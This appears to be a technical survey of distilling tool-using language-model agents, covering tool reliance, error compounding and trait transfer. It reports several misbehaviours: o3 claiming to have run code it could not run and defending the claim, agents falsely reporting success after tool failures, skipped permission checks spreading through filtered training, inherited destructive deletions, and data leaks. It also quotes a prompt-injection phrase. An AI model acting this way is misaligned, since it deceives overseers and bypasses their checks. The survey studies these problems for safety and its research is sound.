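The claim about independence is plainly true of a calculator or a test runner. But the model still chooses what to ask, and a result can be wrong even if it is independent of the model. For example, the drug register may contain a typing error, or somebody may have tampered with it.

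Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how much one wrong tool call harms an agent's final answer, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In some runs, a program intercepted the agent's first call and replaced one important detail with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester for London or one patient's number for another's. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, this raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. Where the calls in the altered runs produced no error messages, the increase was 44.7 percentage points. The agents often failed to notice that the weather report was for the wrong city.

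So keeping a tool doesn't guarantee a true answer, because an agent that trusts its tool will pass on the tool's errors. But keeping the tool does give the pharmacists a single entry to correct, as with the shop's price list.

Gurram's work also shows the value of the record. For 1,040 runs, Gurram checked both the answer alone and the complete record, including the calls and their arguments. The answer was acceptable in 49.4 percent of runs, but only 41.5 percent passed the complete check. About one in six of the acceptable answers therefore came from a run that had left out a required call or made it with the wrong arguments.

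A student's written reasoning is also a record in which a reader can look for internalized errors, but it comes from the model whose work is in doubt. Anthropic gave reasoning models hints and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned the hints. On average, the reasoning was less faithful on harder questions, where a reader most needs to check it.

How much a missing record matters depends on the tool. If a student model multiplies wrongly, anyone with the original order can repeat the calculation years later. If it states a dose, an auditor has to find out what dose the register listed that day. If it deletes a record after hallucinating an approval, the auditor has no decision to check because nobody made one.

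### Calls whose results hardly matter

The record of a tool call is much less valuable if the model ignores the result, because a reader who sees the call will trust the answer more than they should. Cui and colleagues cite two audits of visual tools that suggest models often do this.

In the first, *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. It compared each model's accuracy without the tool, with the tool, and with a tool that secretly returned a random part of the same image. These are the results on V*, the test of small details, in percent.

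| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |

DeepEyes and Thyme did about as well with random crops as with real ones, so what the crops showed can't have mattered much. The last three models did far worse with random crops. They often wrote in their reasoning that the crop didn't show what they had requested, then made another request, frequently until they had used up their calls. Forcing them to answer at that point recovered only part of the lost performance.

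The collapse is in one respect better for an overseer, because these models at least detected that something was wrong. But Qwen3-VL-8B could have answered 84.2 percent of the questions without any tool, so it would have done better to report that the tool was broken and answer on its own.

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of single calls. Let g be the probability that the model gives to the right option minus the probability it gives to the likeliest wrong one. They replaced one crop, kept everything before it the same, and calculated

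evidence gain = g(after the real crop) − g(after a random crop).

With DeepEyes, a call raised g by 0.412 on average when it returned the real crop and by 0.359 when it returned a random one, so most of the model's added confidence came from making the call. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the added confidence came from the crop's content.

They call a run "calling without looking" if g was already above 0.95 before the first call, or if every crop in the run had an evidence gain below 0.01. On V*, 72.8 percent of DeepEyes runs met this definition, compared with 70.7 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 34.6 percent for Mini-o3.

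That label seems too harsh for Qwen3-VL-8B. Random crops lowered its accuracy by 60.7 points, but only 29.3 percent of runs fall outside this group. Even if all of those runs had gone from right to wrong, more than 31 points of the drop would have to come from questions on which the model supposedly wasn't looking.

A model that is nearly certain can also have good reason to check. A nurse who looks up a dose she already knows will usually find what she expected, but the lookup is still worthwhile if a different figure would change her mind. A random crop can't test whether contrary evidence would change the model's answer, because the crop is irrelevant to the question and doesn't contradict that answer. A developer can test whether a permission check affects an agent's behavior by making the tool return "denied" and seeing whether the agent stops.

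The other audit removed the results from training as well. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 trajectories. One version received the cropped images, while the other made the same kinds of calls but always got back a short text saying the image had been skipped. Over six benchmarks, the version trained with images averaged 69.84 and the version trained with the placeholder text averaged 71.23.

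Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a call is the text the model writes before the result arrives, which specifies where to look and what to look for. To test this, they gave another model, Gemini-3-Flash, different parts of 1,000 training examples. It answered 51.2 percent correctly from the question alone, 73.5 percent with the image, and 73.1 percent with the text written before the crop but no image. With both, it reached 79.4 percent, so each contained information the other lacked.

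However, the tool had little chance to help on these benchmarks. The untrained model, answering directly without tools, averages 73.9 on the same six tests, higher than either trained version. If a model can answer from the original image, it doesn't need a second look at part of it.

During reinforcement learning, the version that received real crops stopped calling the tool altogether, while the version that received only placeholders settled at a call rate of 75 percent. A high call rate is therefore poor evidence that a student depends on its tool, or even that the tool works.

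Both audits concern a tool that shows the model more of something it has already seen, and Wang and colleagues state that other tools may behave differently. A model that can guess what is in the corner of a photograph still can't work out today's dose from the name of the drug. The audits do establish that keeping a tool doesn't guarantee keeping the teacher's reliance on it. With the loss mask described earlier, the student practices continuing from tool results, but it can learn to ignore them if the answer was already predictable without them.

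### The argument for internalizing the tool

A student that doesn't call tools is less exposed to other people's failures. Cui and colleagues point out that every tool is a dependency whose errors may reach the final answer. A search engine can go offline, change its ranking or raise its prices. This is a good reason to internalize a calculator if the student is accurate enough. But the hospital wanted the answers to depend on the drug register, and a student that internalized it would still depend on the register as it was on the day of the recordings.

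Calls can also have side effects. A search for a patient's symptoms may disclose them to an outside company, and an agent that repeats a call to an ordering system may order twice. A student that has internalized the tool avoids both problems. But when the side effect is the purpose of the call, the student still has to make the call, because writing "order placed" doesn't place an order. For lookups, developers can often get most of the benefit of internalizing by keeping the tool, giving it read-only access and controlling what the agent may send to it.

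The best argument for internalizing tools is security. An agent that calls tools reads text from outside, and it may obey a sentence on a web page such as "ignore your instructions and forward this file". This attack is called prompt injection. A student that fetches nothing can't receive such a page while it works. Manipulated tool results can still reach it through its training data, but developers have time to inspect those.

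This risk differs greatly between tools. If a calculator can return only a number, its output can't contain an instruction. The same is true of an access system that can return only "approved" or "denied". A developer worried about hostile text can therefore restrict the form of a tool's results before deciding to give up the tool.

Finally, tests of a student without tools are easier to repeat because its weights stay fixed, whereas an agent with a search engine may behave differently because the web has changed. But developers can freeze tools for a test too. Gurram's weather, medical and retail tools were simulations that always gave the same result for the same request, and replaying 10,396 logged results reproduced all of them. The calendar was harder to replay because several sessions shared it and changed its contents.

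A test can also go out of date along with the student. The student that recommends 20 milligrams will keep passing a test written before the register changed. If the agent still calls the register, the developer can check separately that the register matches the pharmacists' decisions and that the agent reports whatever the register contains. The second check stays valid when a dose changes.

Cotra's proviso about non-learned components applies to these replies, because someone still has to make sure the agent can safely trust the register, the access system and the test runner.

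### Claimed tool use that never happened

All of these arguments assume that an overseer can tell whether the agent used a tool. Models sometimes claim to have used one when they haven't.

Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behavior, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) reports that the model often claimed to have run code anyway, and in some conversations said it had done so on its own laptop. When users challenged the claim, the model tended to defend it with more fabrications. Transluce found similar claims from two other OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini.

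The investigation did not establish why the models made these claims, but its researchers suggested several causes. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model little incentive to say that it can't do something. Imitating the use of a code tool may have helped the models reach correct answers in training. The models also couldn't see their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so they might have had to make up an explanation when asked about an earlier answer.

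In a related case, Halstead and Westover told o3-mini to carry out an algorithm exactly as written. They present the result as an example of a model claiming to have done a task it couldn't do, and they interpret o3-mini's private reasoning as deliberate deception. They suspect that deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules, caused this behavior, but they also offer other hypotheses and propose experiments to distinguish between them.

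Gurram's measurements suggest a more ordinary cause. Across thirteen models, the share of runs in which a model reported tool results without having run any call ranged from 0 to 42.5 percent. These are minimum figures, because fixed rules detected only the clear cases. Much of the problem came from the host program, which didn't stop the model after a call. If a model wrote a call and a final answer together, the program accepted the answer and never ran the call. This is the same failure described earlier for students that learn to predict observations, but these were ordinary models without such training.

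People don't reliably notice when an agent gives a plausible result without running any tool. Three annotators labeled 100 of Gurram's runs by comparing the answers with descriptions of the tasks. In eight of the runs, the majority accepted such a result.

A tool can also run and fail, and the agent must then decide what to report. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which the model could see that a tool had failed, for example because a file was missing or the system had denied permission. They tried three sets of instructions, the last of which required the model to fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

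| Instructions | Claims success falsely | Invents details | Gives a useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limitations and don't claim unsupported results | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in the four fields | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The errors occurred mostly in tasks that put pressure on the model. Under the basic instructions, the first three models tested falsely claimed success in 85.0 percent of responses when the user insisted that they choose from given answers, but almost never did so in neutral tasks. The overall rate of 22.8 percent therefore depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind Zhu and colleagues included. Every tool in the benchmark failed, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the four fields would also make models too cautious when tools work.

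Tool failures are more dangerous when they aren't reported as errors. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made tools return unusable results in 1,024 test items. The models gave no dishonest responses when the result was marked "error", but up to 45.3 percent of responses were dishonest when it was marked "ok" and the value was empty, corrupted, out of date or otherwise unusable. The lack of dishonesty after marked errors mostly fits what Zhu and colleagues found in neutral tasks, where the models could also see the failure and had no reason to hide it.

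Sethi and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of a named failure state, and the success of the four fields in the other benchmark supports this. Distillation can make the problem worse if a developer keeps only trajectories that ended in a correct answer, because the student then sees few examples of a teacher reporting that a lookup failed and stopping.

### Rewritten reasoning and measurements nobody made

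A developer who internalizes a tool by rewriting its traces as reasoning also has to consider what the rewritten text claims. Suppose a depth tool returned 3.1 meters for the distance to a chair. The rewritten reasoning could express this in several ways:

- "I measured the distance, and it is 3.1 meters."
- "The chair is 3.1 meters away."
- "Judging by its size in the picture, the chair is about 3 meters away."

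The first sentence is true when the teacher writes it, because the teacher had a measurement, but false when the student writes it at deployment, because the student has no depth tool. The second sentence doesn't mention a measurement, but its precision suggests one. The third describes something the student can do, although the student may not have reached the figure that way.

None of the research on trace rewriting described here tested whether the wording affects what students later claim. The concern is reasonable, because training on rewritten traces can lead a student to make up figures that its teacher looked up. This doesn't mean the student will lie when asked how it got a figure, since the data doesn't include that question.

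Shao and colleagues saw something similar in a student they trained on calls without the accompanying reasoning. It kept writing commands to crop the image, received only placeholders, and continued as if it had seen the region. The Tool-to-Self student also writes the observation itself. This is a useful way of working, but a reader who sees a request followed by a result will assume that a tool ran.

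Transluce suggests that imitating a tool may improve accuracy, and Tool-to-Self does this on purpose. Whether the imitation is a successful internalization or a false claim therefore depends on what the output leads its reader to believe. Developers can reduce the risk of misleading readers by marking observations the agent wrote itself as estimates, both in the training data and in what users see. Such a label would not help with a permission check, because an estimated approval does not authorize the agent to act.

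A developer could test whether wording matters by training three students on the same trajectories, changing only which of the three descriptions of the distance each student sees. The developer would then ask each student where its figures came from and count how many of its answers include a claim to have measured something.

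## Errors and changed values over repeated rounds of distillation

A student that makes one mistake in a hundred may be good enough to deploy but a poor starting point for the next round of distillation, because the student's answers are used to build that round's training data. A student can also pass on changed habits that accuracy tests don't measure.

### How errors multiply

Evans and colleagues describe a loop that groups tasks into levels of difficulty. The model learns the easiest level from known solutions. Nobody supplies correct answers for the harder levels, so the model learns each one from solutions it assembles from its own answers to easier tasks. OpenAI says this is how iterated amplification differs from the method behind AlphaGo Zero, since iterated amplification has to build a training signal from scratch while AlphaGo Zero's method strengthens an existing one.

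A simple model shows what this can do to errors. Suppose every task needs three sub-answers, all three must be right, and errors are independent of each other. Suppose also that each distillation adds one percentage point of error. If eₙ is the student's error rate after round n and s is the number of sub-answers that come from the student, then

eₙ₊₁ = 1 − (1 − eₙ)ˢ + 0.01.

The remaining sub-answers come from a tool that is always correct. These are the error rates in percent for a student that starts at 1 percent.

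| Source of the three sub-answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from the student | 1.0 | 4.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 |
| Two from the student, one from a tool | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| One from the student, two from tools | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

While errors are rare, each round multiplies the error rate by about s and adds one point. With s = 3 the rate roughly triples each round, and with s = 1 it rises by about one point. Pricing an order in a foreign currency could fit the last row if the student works out what the customer wants, a calculator does the multiplication, and a search engine supplies the exchange rate.

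The top row grows mostly because the tasks get larger. A task in round 3 rests on 27 answers from the starting model, so even with perfect distillation, the chance that at least one is wrong would be about 24 percent. The bottom row avoids this growth only if tools can still supply two of the three sub-answers when the tasks get harder. For example, a calculator can add a thousand invoices as reliably as two, but it can't determine which invoices belong in the total.

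### When the assumptions fail

Tools are rarely exact in practice, because the student can send them the wrong question. If each of the two tool results is wrong 2 percent of the time for this reason, the bottom row changes to 5.9, 10.6 and 15.2 percent. After three rounds, 15.2 percent is still far better than 33.9 percent, but more than a third of the protection from errors is lost.

Errors are also rarely independent. If one misreading of the order spoils all three sub-answers, the chance that something is wrong stays close to eₙ instead of 3eₙ, and a student working without tools does as well as the bottom row. But such errors are harder to find, because the three answers will agree and comparing them won't expose the misreading. The next student can also learn a consistent mistake as if it were a rule, whereas training tends to average out mistakes that follow no pattern.

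Checking answers before training has the largest effect on the error rate. Suppose the developer can detect and remove 80 percent of the wrong answers before training on the rest. If the student supplies all three sub-answers, the error rate then goes to 1.6, 2.0 and 2.2 percent in successive rounds and levels off below 3 percent. Roughly, errors stop compounding when the share of wrong answers that the check misses, times s, is less than one. A tool can provide the check even if the student no longer calls it. For example, a developer who wants a student to multiply without a calculator can still use one to check every product in the training data.

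### Search agents retrained on their own work

Unlike this model, published loops for tool-using agents usually draw on questions of similar difficulty in every round, and most check the final answers against a key.

In an early example, *ReST meets ReAct*, Aksitov (2023) prompted a large model to act as a search agent, then retrained it on its own trajectories. The method used a language model to rank candidate steps and did not filter the trajectories for correct answers. The large model scored 70.3 percent before training, 74.0 after one round and 76.1 after two. The smallest student improved from 54.4 percent in the first round to 65.9 in the second. Two rounds are too few to show whether a loop judged only by a model would keep improving. *EvolveSearch* (2025) alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the agent's own runs and also reports gains with each iteration.

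Liang, Ma and Chen (2026), in *Search-E1*, give more detail. Their agent, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters, can send up to four queries per question to a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. Each cycle has two stages:

1. **Exploration.** The model answers each question several times. Reinforcement learning makes the runs that ended in the correct answer more likely.
2. **Consolidation.** Liang and colleagues pick a successful run with few searches and show its queries to a frozen copy of the model, without the results or the answer. This copy then judges new runs by the current model, token by token, and training moves the model toward the copy's judgments.

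The second stage uses on-policy self-distillation, as Tool-to-Self does, but for the opposite purpose, to keep the model using the tool. The 3B model answered 41.5 percent of questions correctly after the first exploration stage, 42.1 percent after the first consolidation, 42.9 percent after the second exploration, and 44.0 percent after three full cycles. The gain from consolidation shrank from 0.6 points in the first cycle to 0.3 in the last. Reinforcement learning alone, run for as many steps as the whole loop, peaked at 42.7 percent and then declined.

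One variant shows how easily repeated distillation can reduce tool use. When the frozen copy could see the retrieved passages and the answer as well as the queries, the student's searches fell from 2.12 to 1.38 per run. Its accuracy dropped to 42.0 percent, below the 42.6 percent it reached with three rounds of reinforcement learning and no distillation. A copy that already has the answer has little need to search, and the student learned to imitate that behavior.

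The most accurate checkpoint from one round was also not the best starting point for the next. During the second consolidation, accuracy rose steadily from 42.9 to 43.8 percent, while the model's answers became less varied. Liang and colleagues measured variety as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The final checkpoint retained 69 percent of its starting entropy, and the next exploration stage reached only 43.2 percent accuracy from it. The same stage reached 43.7 percent from an earlier checkpoint that retained 86 percent of the entropy. They therefore begin the next exploration stage from the most accurate checkpoint that retains at least 85 percent.

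These results don't test the top row of the error model, because a wrong answer in one cycle did not become a training target in the next. The encyclopedia, the answer key and the program that compares answers stayed the same in every cycle. The results suggest that a loop with a fixed tool and answer key can improve for several rounds before it levels off.

### Why AlphaZero still searches

AlphaZero has the same kind of protection because a fixed game simulator applies the rules. The simulator determines which moves are legal and who has won, regardless of the network's predictions. Evans and colleagues describe iterated distillation and amplification as a similar method in which a learned model of human reasoning steps replaces the simulator.

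Suppose the network wrongly rates a chess move as safe. The search plays out some of the continuations, and if they lead to a loss, the network's next training target will rate the move lower. The network's errors can still distort the search where it isn't deep enough, but each round applies the exact rules of chess again, and the games end with true results.

The decision to use search when AlphaZero plays is thus separate from the decision to use it in training. The network could choose moves alone during play, but the designers keep the search because the combination is stronger. Training needs the search, because without it the network would have nothing better than itself to imitate. A developer of a tool-using agent has the same two decisions to make. For example, the developer can use a calculator in every round of distillation and still deploy a student that no longer calls it.

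The comparison with AlphaZero is limited because the rules of chess include the goal of the game. The simulator that keeps AlphaZero's calculations accurate therefore also defines its goal. For an agent that handles invoices, a calculator guards against arithmetic errors in every round of distillation but has no effect on whether the agent still asks before it deletes a record.

### Less refusal after harmless training

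Training an agent on harmless tasks can change how it responds to harmful ones. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or programming, then gave the trained agents ordinary and harmful tasks. These are the results for web browsing, in percent, before and after training.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
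|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |

All three agents completed at least twice as many harmful tasks after training. Part of the increase comes from greater competence, since an agent that can't operate a website can't do much harm on it. Refusals are a better sign of what an agent is inclined to do. Llama refused far less often after training, while the other two refused slightly more. In programming, refusals fell for all five models that Hahm and colleagues tested, from 19.9 to 3.2 percent for Gemini-2.0-flash but only from 40.1 to 37.0 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

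The likely cause is that every training demonstration begins with an action. Before training, Llama began every refusal of a harmful web task with "I cannot". Training makes an action the most probable opening, so a refusal becomes unlikely. When Hahm and colleagues put "I can't" at the start of the trained agent's replies, it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22.4 to 10.3 percent. Their proposed method, which searches automatically for better openings, raised refusals of harmful web tasks by 68.3 percent on average and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by 1.8 percent.

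This was a single round of training, and it is an open question whether refusals would keep falling over further rounds. If the new trajectories also contained only completed tasks, however, nothing in the loop would restore the lost refusals.

### Why correct answers don't select for intent

Keeping only successful trajectories is a sensible way to select for skill, but it can't distinguish between runs that reached the same result in different ways, such as one where the agent looked up a drug dose and one where it remembered the dose. It can even favor the run that used the worse method.

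Take the office agent that has to ask an access system before it deletes a record. Suppose that in 10 percent of its runs it skips the check and deletes the record anyway. Those runs always complete the task. When the agent does ask, it completes the task only if the system approves. If the developer keeps completed tasks and each student copies the habits in its data in proportion, then

oddsₙ₊₁ = oddsₙ × P(completed | skips the check) / P(completed | asks),

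where the odds are the share of runs that skip the check divided by the share that ask.

If the system approves 98 percent of requests, the share of runs that skip the check rises from 10 to 12 percent over ten rounds. If it approves 80 percent, the share rises to 51 percent. The share rises because the filter favors runs in which the request could not be refused. In this example, that happens even though no student makes an arithmetic error and no developer wants the change.

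Leaving the access system connected doesn't help, because the habit that spreads is not calling it. A host program that blocks any unapproved deletion would help, since it works regardless of what the student has learned. The developer can also change the filter to treat stopping after a refusal as a success and to discard any run that deletes without asking. This only addresses habits the developer has thought of and can recognize in a trajectory.

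### Traits that pass through filtered data

Some traits seem to pass from teacher to student through data in which nobody can find them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat it:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves an animal, such as cats or wolves.
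2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes everything except numbers and separators.
3. The student trains on 10,000 of these sequences without seeing the teacher's prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favorite animal is.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before distillation and in 50.4 percent after distillation from a teacher model that favored wolves.

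Nief and colleagues also concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable channel. They trained with LoRA, which, like QLoRA, trains only a small addition to the weights. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. The student that reached 50.4 percent had the same opening instructions in training and testing, and it fell to 12.9 percent without them.

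This is less reassuring about agents than it sounds, because LoRA is a common way to train a student cheaply and developers normally deploy an agent with the same instructions it had in training.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) looked for the effect in agents. The researchers trained a teacher on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as recording test results in a log. A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained one of 25 word patterns, such as "delet" and "purg". The student trained only on the remaining plans.

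The researchers tested the student on tasks where it could either delete something or take a milder action, such as archiving it. The student could look things up before acting, and its actions took effect in a simulated system. It irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of episodes, compared with 6.4 percent for the untrained model. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions instead of deletions, did so in 11.2 percent, so the trait accounts for most of the increase.

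The result varied greatly between training runs. In a simpler test that recorded only the student's first action, three students trained with different random seeds chose a destructive action in 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent of trials. A language model that inspected the filtered plans found only 1 of 1,200 to remove, and the students still acquired the trait. When the task explicitly forbade deletion, the students mostly obeyed.

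How the preference gets through is unclear. Dang and colleagues point out that the filter removed between 39 and 84 percent of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the control teachers'. The set of tasks that survived could carry information that reading the plans one at a time wouldn't reveal. But larger models passed on the trait even though the filter kept most of their data, so the selection of tasks can't be the whole explanation.

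Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested the filter directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 tool trajectories in which the agent sometimes did something harmful, such as shutting down another agent's process. Gemini then removed the harmful steps to make a second set. A third set was harmless from the start. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on each set and measured how often it leaked confidential information in a test scenario from Anthropic.

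| Training data | Runs with a leak (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
| Trajectories with harmful actions | 24.9 |
| The same trajectories with the harmful actions removed | 24.6 |
| Harmless trajectories by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 |
| Harmless trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0 |
| A public set of tool-use data | 7.3 |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Trajectories that Gemini wrote without harmful instructions still produced more than half of the increase, so the harmful instructions account for less than half. The evidence is narrow, since Dixit trained a single model and the leaking test used one prompt. The trained models also showed no scheming in another set of tests. Still, leaking doesn't resemble the actions in the training data, so a developer who tested only for those actions would have missed it.

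### Distillation as a way to remove unwanted traits

The opposite hope is that a student can learn what its teacher can do and leave behind what the teacher is inclined to do. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from an organization that works on AI safety, sets out the case. It considers a powerful model that its developers suspect of serious misalignment, and proposes to train a weaker model to imitate it. The proposal has several conditions:

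- The developers are confident that the weaker model isn't seriously misaligned to begin with. It could be the base model from which the powerful one came, before reinforcement learning.
- They can find tasks on which the powerful model shows its abilities without the unwanted tendency.
- They can detect and remove most of the remaining bad trajectories.
- The tendency came from some feature of the original training that the abilities don't require.

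Suppose a model had to practice in environments where it could cheat, and learned to do so. The developers may have been unable to remove the cheating at the time, because the model was also learning useful things from those runs. Once the model has its abilities, they can record it on any tasks they like, including ones on which it works honestly, and train the base model on those recordings. This takes much less compute than the original reinforcement learning, so the developers can try several times.

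Redwood Research calls such techniques mildly to moderately promising but lists ways they can fail. Some bad trajectories may be too subtle to detect. The student may also reconstruct the teacher's tendencies from the exact pattern of its behavior, even if no single trajectory contains anything bad. Or these tendencies may return because training a capable model tends to produce them.

The subliminal experiments are relevant to the second of these failures. Dang and colleagues summarize earlier work as showing that traits pass mainly between models that share a base, as the teacher and student do in Redwood Research's central example. Nief and colleagues found that training all the weights made the effect disappear for animal preferences. If the same is true of an agent's habits, developers could avoid some of the risk by training all the weights, but nobody has shown this.

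Students can also inherit good traits. Dang and colleagues' careful teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions. On tasks that called for deletion, its students chose a reversible action in 82.7 percent of trials, compared with 1.0 percent for the untrained model. The filter hadn't removed reversible actions from the data, so this may be ordinary imitation. The students were too cautious for these tasks, but the result suggests that the choice of teacher matters at least as much as the filter.

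For repeated rounds of distillation, the proposal suggests starting every student from the same trusted base model instead of continuing to train the previous student. Weight changes would then not accumulate across rounds, and a trait could pass to the next round only through the trajectories.

### What to hold fixed and what to measure

A retained tool can provide a constant for comparing rounds of distillation. If the calculator is the same in round 5 as in round 1 but the agent prices orders less accurately, the student must have changed. A developer can also compare tool calls across rounds, for example to check whether later students still search for the exchange rate.

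Live search engines are less useful as a fixed point because their results change. Liang and colleagues' frozen encyclopedia avoids this problem, but a student could memorize it over many rounds. To detect that, the developer would need a second collection the student hasn't seen. A coding agent's tests are a fixed point only if the agent can't edit them.

The developer has to build a similar reference for the agent's aims from test situations, because no tool provides one. The developer can run the same kinds of tests after every round.

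| Measurement | What a change can reveal |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on new questions, with and without tools | Growing errors, or lost skill with the tool |
| Calls per task | A shift from looking things up to remembering them |
| Behavior when a tool returns "denied" or an altered value | Calls whose results no longer affect the agent |
| Refusals and completions on harmful requests | A weaker tendency to refuse |
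| First action when both deleting and archiving are possible | A preference that the training data didn't show |
| Variety among answers to the same question | Less room for improvement in the next round |

Testing during a round is also useful. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined models that learned to write insecure code and then became misaligned on unrelated questions. The models mastered the task at earlier checkpoints than those where the misalignment appeared, so stopping earlier could keep the skill and avoid most of the misalignment. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints weren't accessible, training at 3 percent of the usual learning rate removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and preserved 97.7 percent of the task performance. The training data was code, not recordings of tool use, so agents may behave differently.

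Dang and colleagues recommend testing the behavior of both teacher and student instead of relying on inspection of the data. Developers also have to test the particular student they will deploy, because students trained on much the same kind of data with different random seeds can behave very differently, as the three in this study did.

Slow changes are the hardest to detect. With 1,000 test runs per model, a rise in destructive actions from 5 to 7 percent is just under two standard errors, so it could still be chance. If the rate rises by one point per round, every comparison with the previous student will look harmless, but after ten rounds the rate will have gone from 5 to 15 percent. The developer should keep the first model and compare every later student with both it and the previous student.
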